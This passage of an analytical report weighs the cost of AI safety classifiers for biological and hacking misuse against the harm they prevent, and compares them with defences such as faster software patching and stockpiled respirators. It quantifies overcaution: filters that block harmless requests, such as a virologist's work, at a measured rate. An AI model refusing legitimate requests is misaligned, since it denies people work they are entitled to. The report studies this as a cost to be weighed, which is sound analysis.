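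Biological filters now take much less computing to run. Sharma and colleagues reported that Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a figure of about 1 per cent for the newer system. Cunningham and colleagues give 3.5 per cent for their production version, measured relative to the previous system. If that means 3.5 per cent of the earlier 23.7, it comes to 0.8 per cent of the model's computing, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure.

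The filters probably cost more in blocked harmless requests than in extra computing. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on running its models and answers a billion requests a day. One per cent more computing costs about $8 million a month. At the measured refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, the filters block 15 million requests a month. If all of those are harmless and each refusal wastes $5 of somebody's time, that adds $75 million, for a total of about $83 million a month. Some refusals would cost far more than $5, such as one that makes a virologist lose a week's work.

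At the survey's estimate of 100 deaths a month, filters at this price are worth having if φ is above about 0.1. But attackers can switch to another company, so several companies may need filters before any attacker has to wait. If five companies each pay $83 million, φ has to be almost 0.5. At the hypothetical trial's 33 deaths a month, five sets of filters would cost more than they saved even if φ were 1. At Righetti's 1,000 deaths, all five sets would be worth having at φ = 0.05.

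Under the same cost assumption, five months of hacking filters at one company would cost $415 million. Assuming damage falls in proportion to the number of open flaws, the filters would break even when attacks on known flaws would otherwise do about $1.6 billion of damage if φ = 1, or $3 billion if φ = 0.5. The real thresholds may well be higher, because hacking filters also refuse many requests from defenders.

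### Which input matters most

The value of a month of delay depends far more on the size of the biological danger than on any other number. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. Righetti's 90 per cent range for yearly deaths with capable AI is 1,200 to 305,000. Raising φ from 0.5 to 1 only doubles the value of a delay.

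Better laboratory trials would not remove most of this uncertainty. Righetti attributes the wide range mainly to uncertainty about how many trained biologists would want to start an epidemic and how deadly the worst epidemics could be. His model also multiplies its inputs together. If AI raised science graduates' success in the laboratory to 10 per cent and nothing else changed, the model would still give fewer than 10,000 deaths a year. If, in addition, one in a million of those able to attack tried each year, it would give more than 100,000.

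However, φ is the input that governments and developers can do most about.

### A longer delay or a faster defence

Finishing a defence one month earlier removes a month of exposure, while delaying attackers by a month removes only φ months. At φ = 0.5, finishing a month earlier removes as much exposure as delaying attackers by two months.

Some defensive work is also cheap to bring forward. If reusable respirators for American essential workers cost $1.5 billion and last ten years, buying them a month earlier costs about $12.5 million, ignoring interest and replacement filters, because they must also be replaced a month earlier. At $8.75 million a life, buying them earlier is worthwhile if it prevents one or two of the 100 deaths expected in that month. However, the 100 deaths are worldwide, and these respirators would mainly protect Americans.

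For known software flaws, suppose attackers gain access n days after defenders learn of a batch of flaws with a half-life of h days. The total exposure from then on is proportional to

h × 2^(−n/h)

If the half-life of third-party flaws (h) is 358 days and attackers are already delayed by 152 days (n), delaying them another month reduces exposure by about 6 per cent, provided defenders keep working. Shortening the half-life by 16 days has the same effect, and also helps with every flaw discovered later. If companies fixed third-party flaws as fast as the average flaw, which has a half-life of 243 days, exposure would fall by 41 per cent. Achieving the same reduction through delay would take nine more months, which is more than a safeguard can add while open models trail by four to seven months.

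Some companies already fix flaws much faster than that. Veracode's *State of Software Security 2025* (2025) reports that leading organisations fix half of their flaws in five weeks, while lagging ones take over a year. In the Cyentia Institute's *2025 State of Software Security* (2025), a summary of the same research, teams with interactive security training take 5 months to fix half of their flaws and untrained teams take 12.6. The training may not be the cause, since well-run companies are probably more likely to provide it. An older Cyentia report, *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, found that companies fixed flaws in Microsoft products 15 times faster than flaws in products from Oracle, HP or IBM, which suggests that automatic and scheduled updates help a great deal.

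Working faster to fix every flaw may still not be enough. The Cyentia Institute's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) recommends focusing on severe, exploitable flaws in the most important applications. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell project saves companies some of the work by preparing repairs that many of them can use. Red Hat (2026) reports more than 6,500 repaired components at the project's commercial launch.

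The $5 billion committed to Lightwell would pay for about five years of filters at the company in the example. Unlike the delay from filters, Lightwell's repairs remain useful after attackers get an open model. But a developer can switch on a filter in a day, while thousands of companies may need years to change how they install repairs. A delay is therefore most useful while they make that change.
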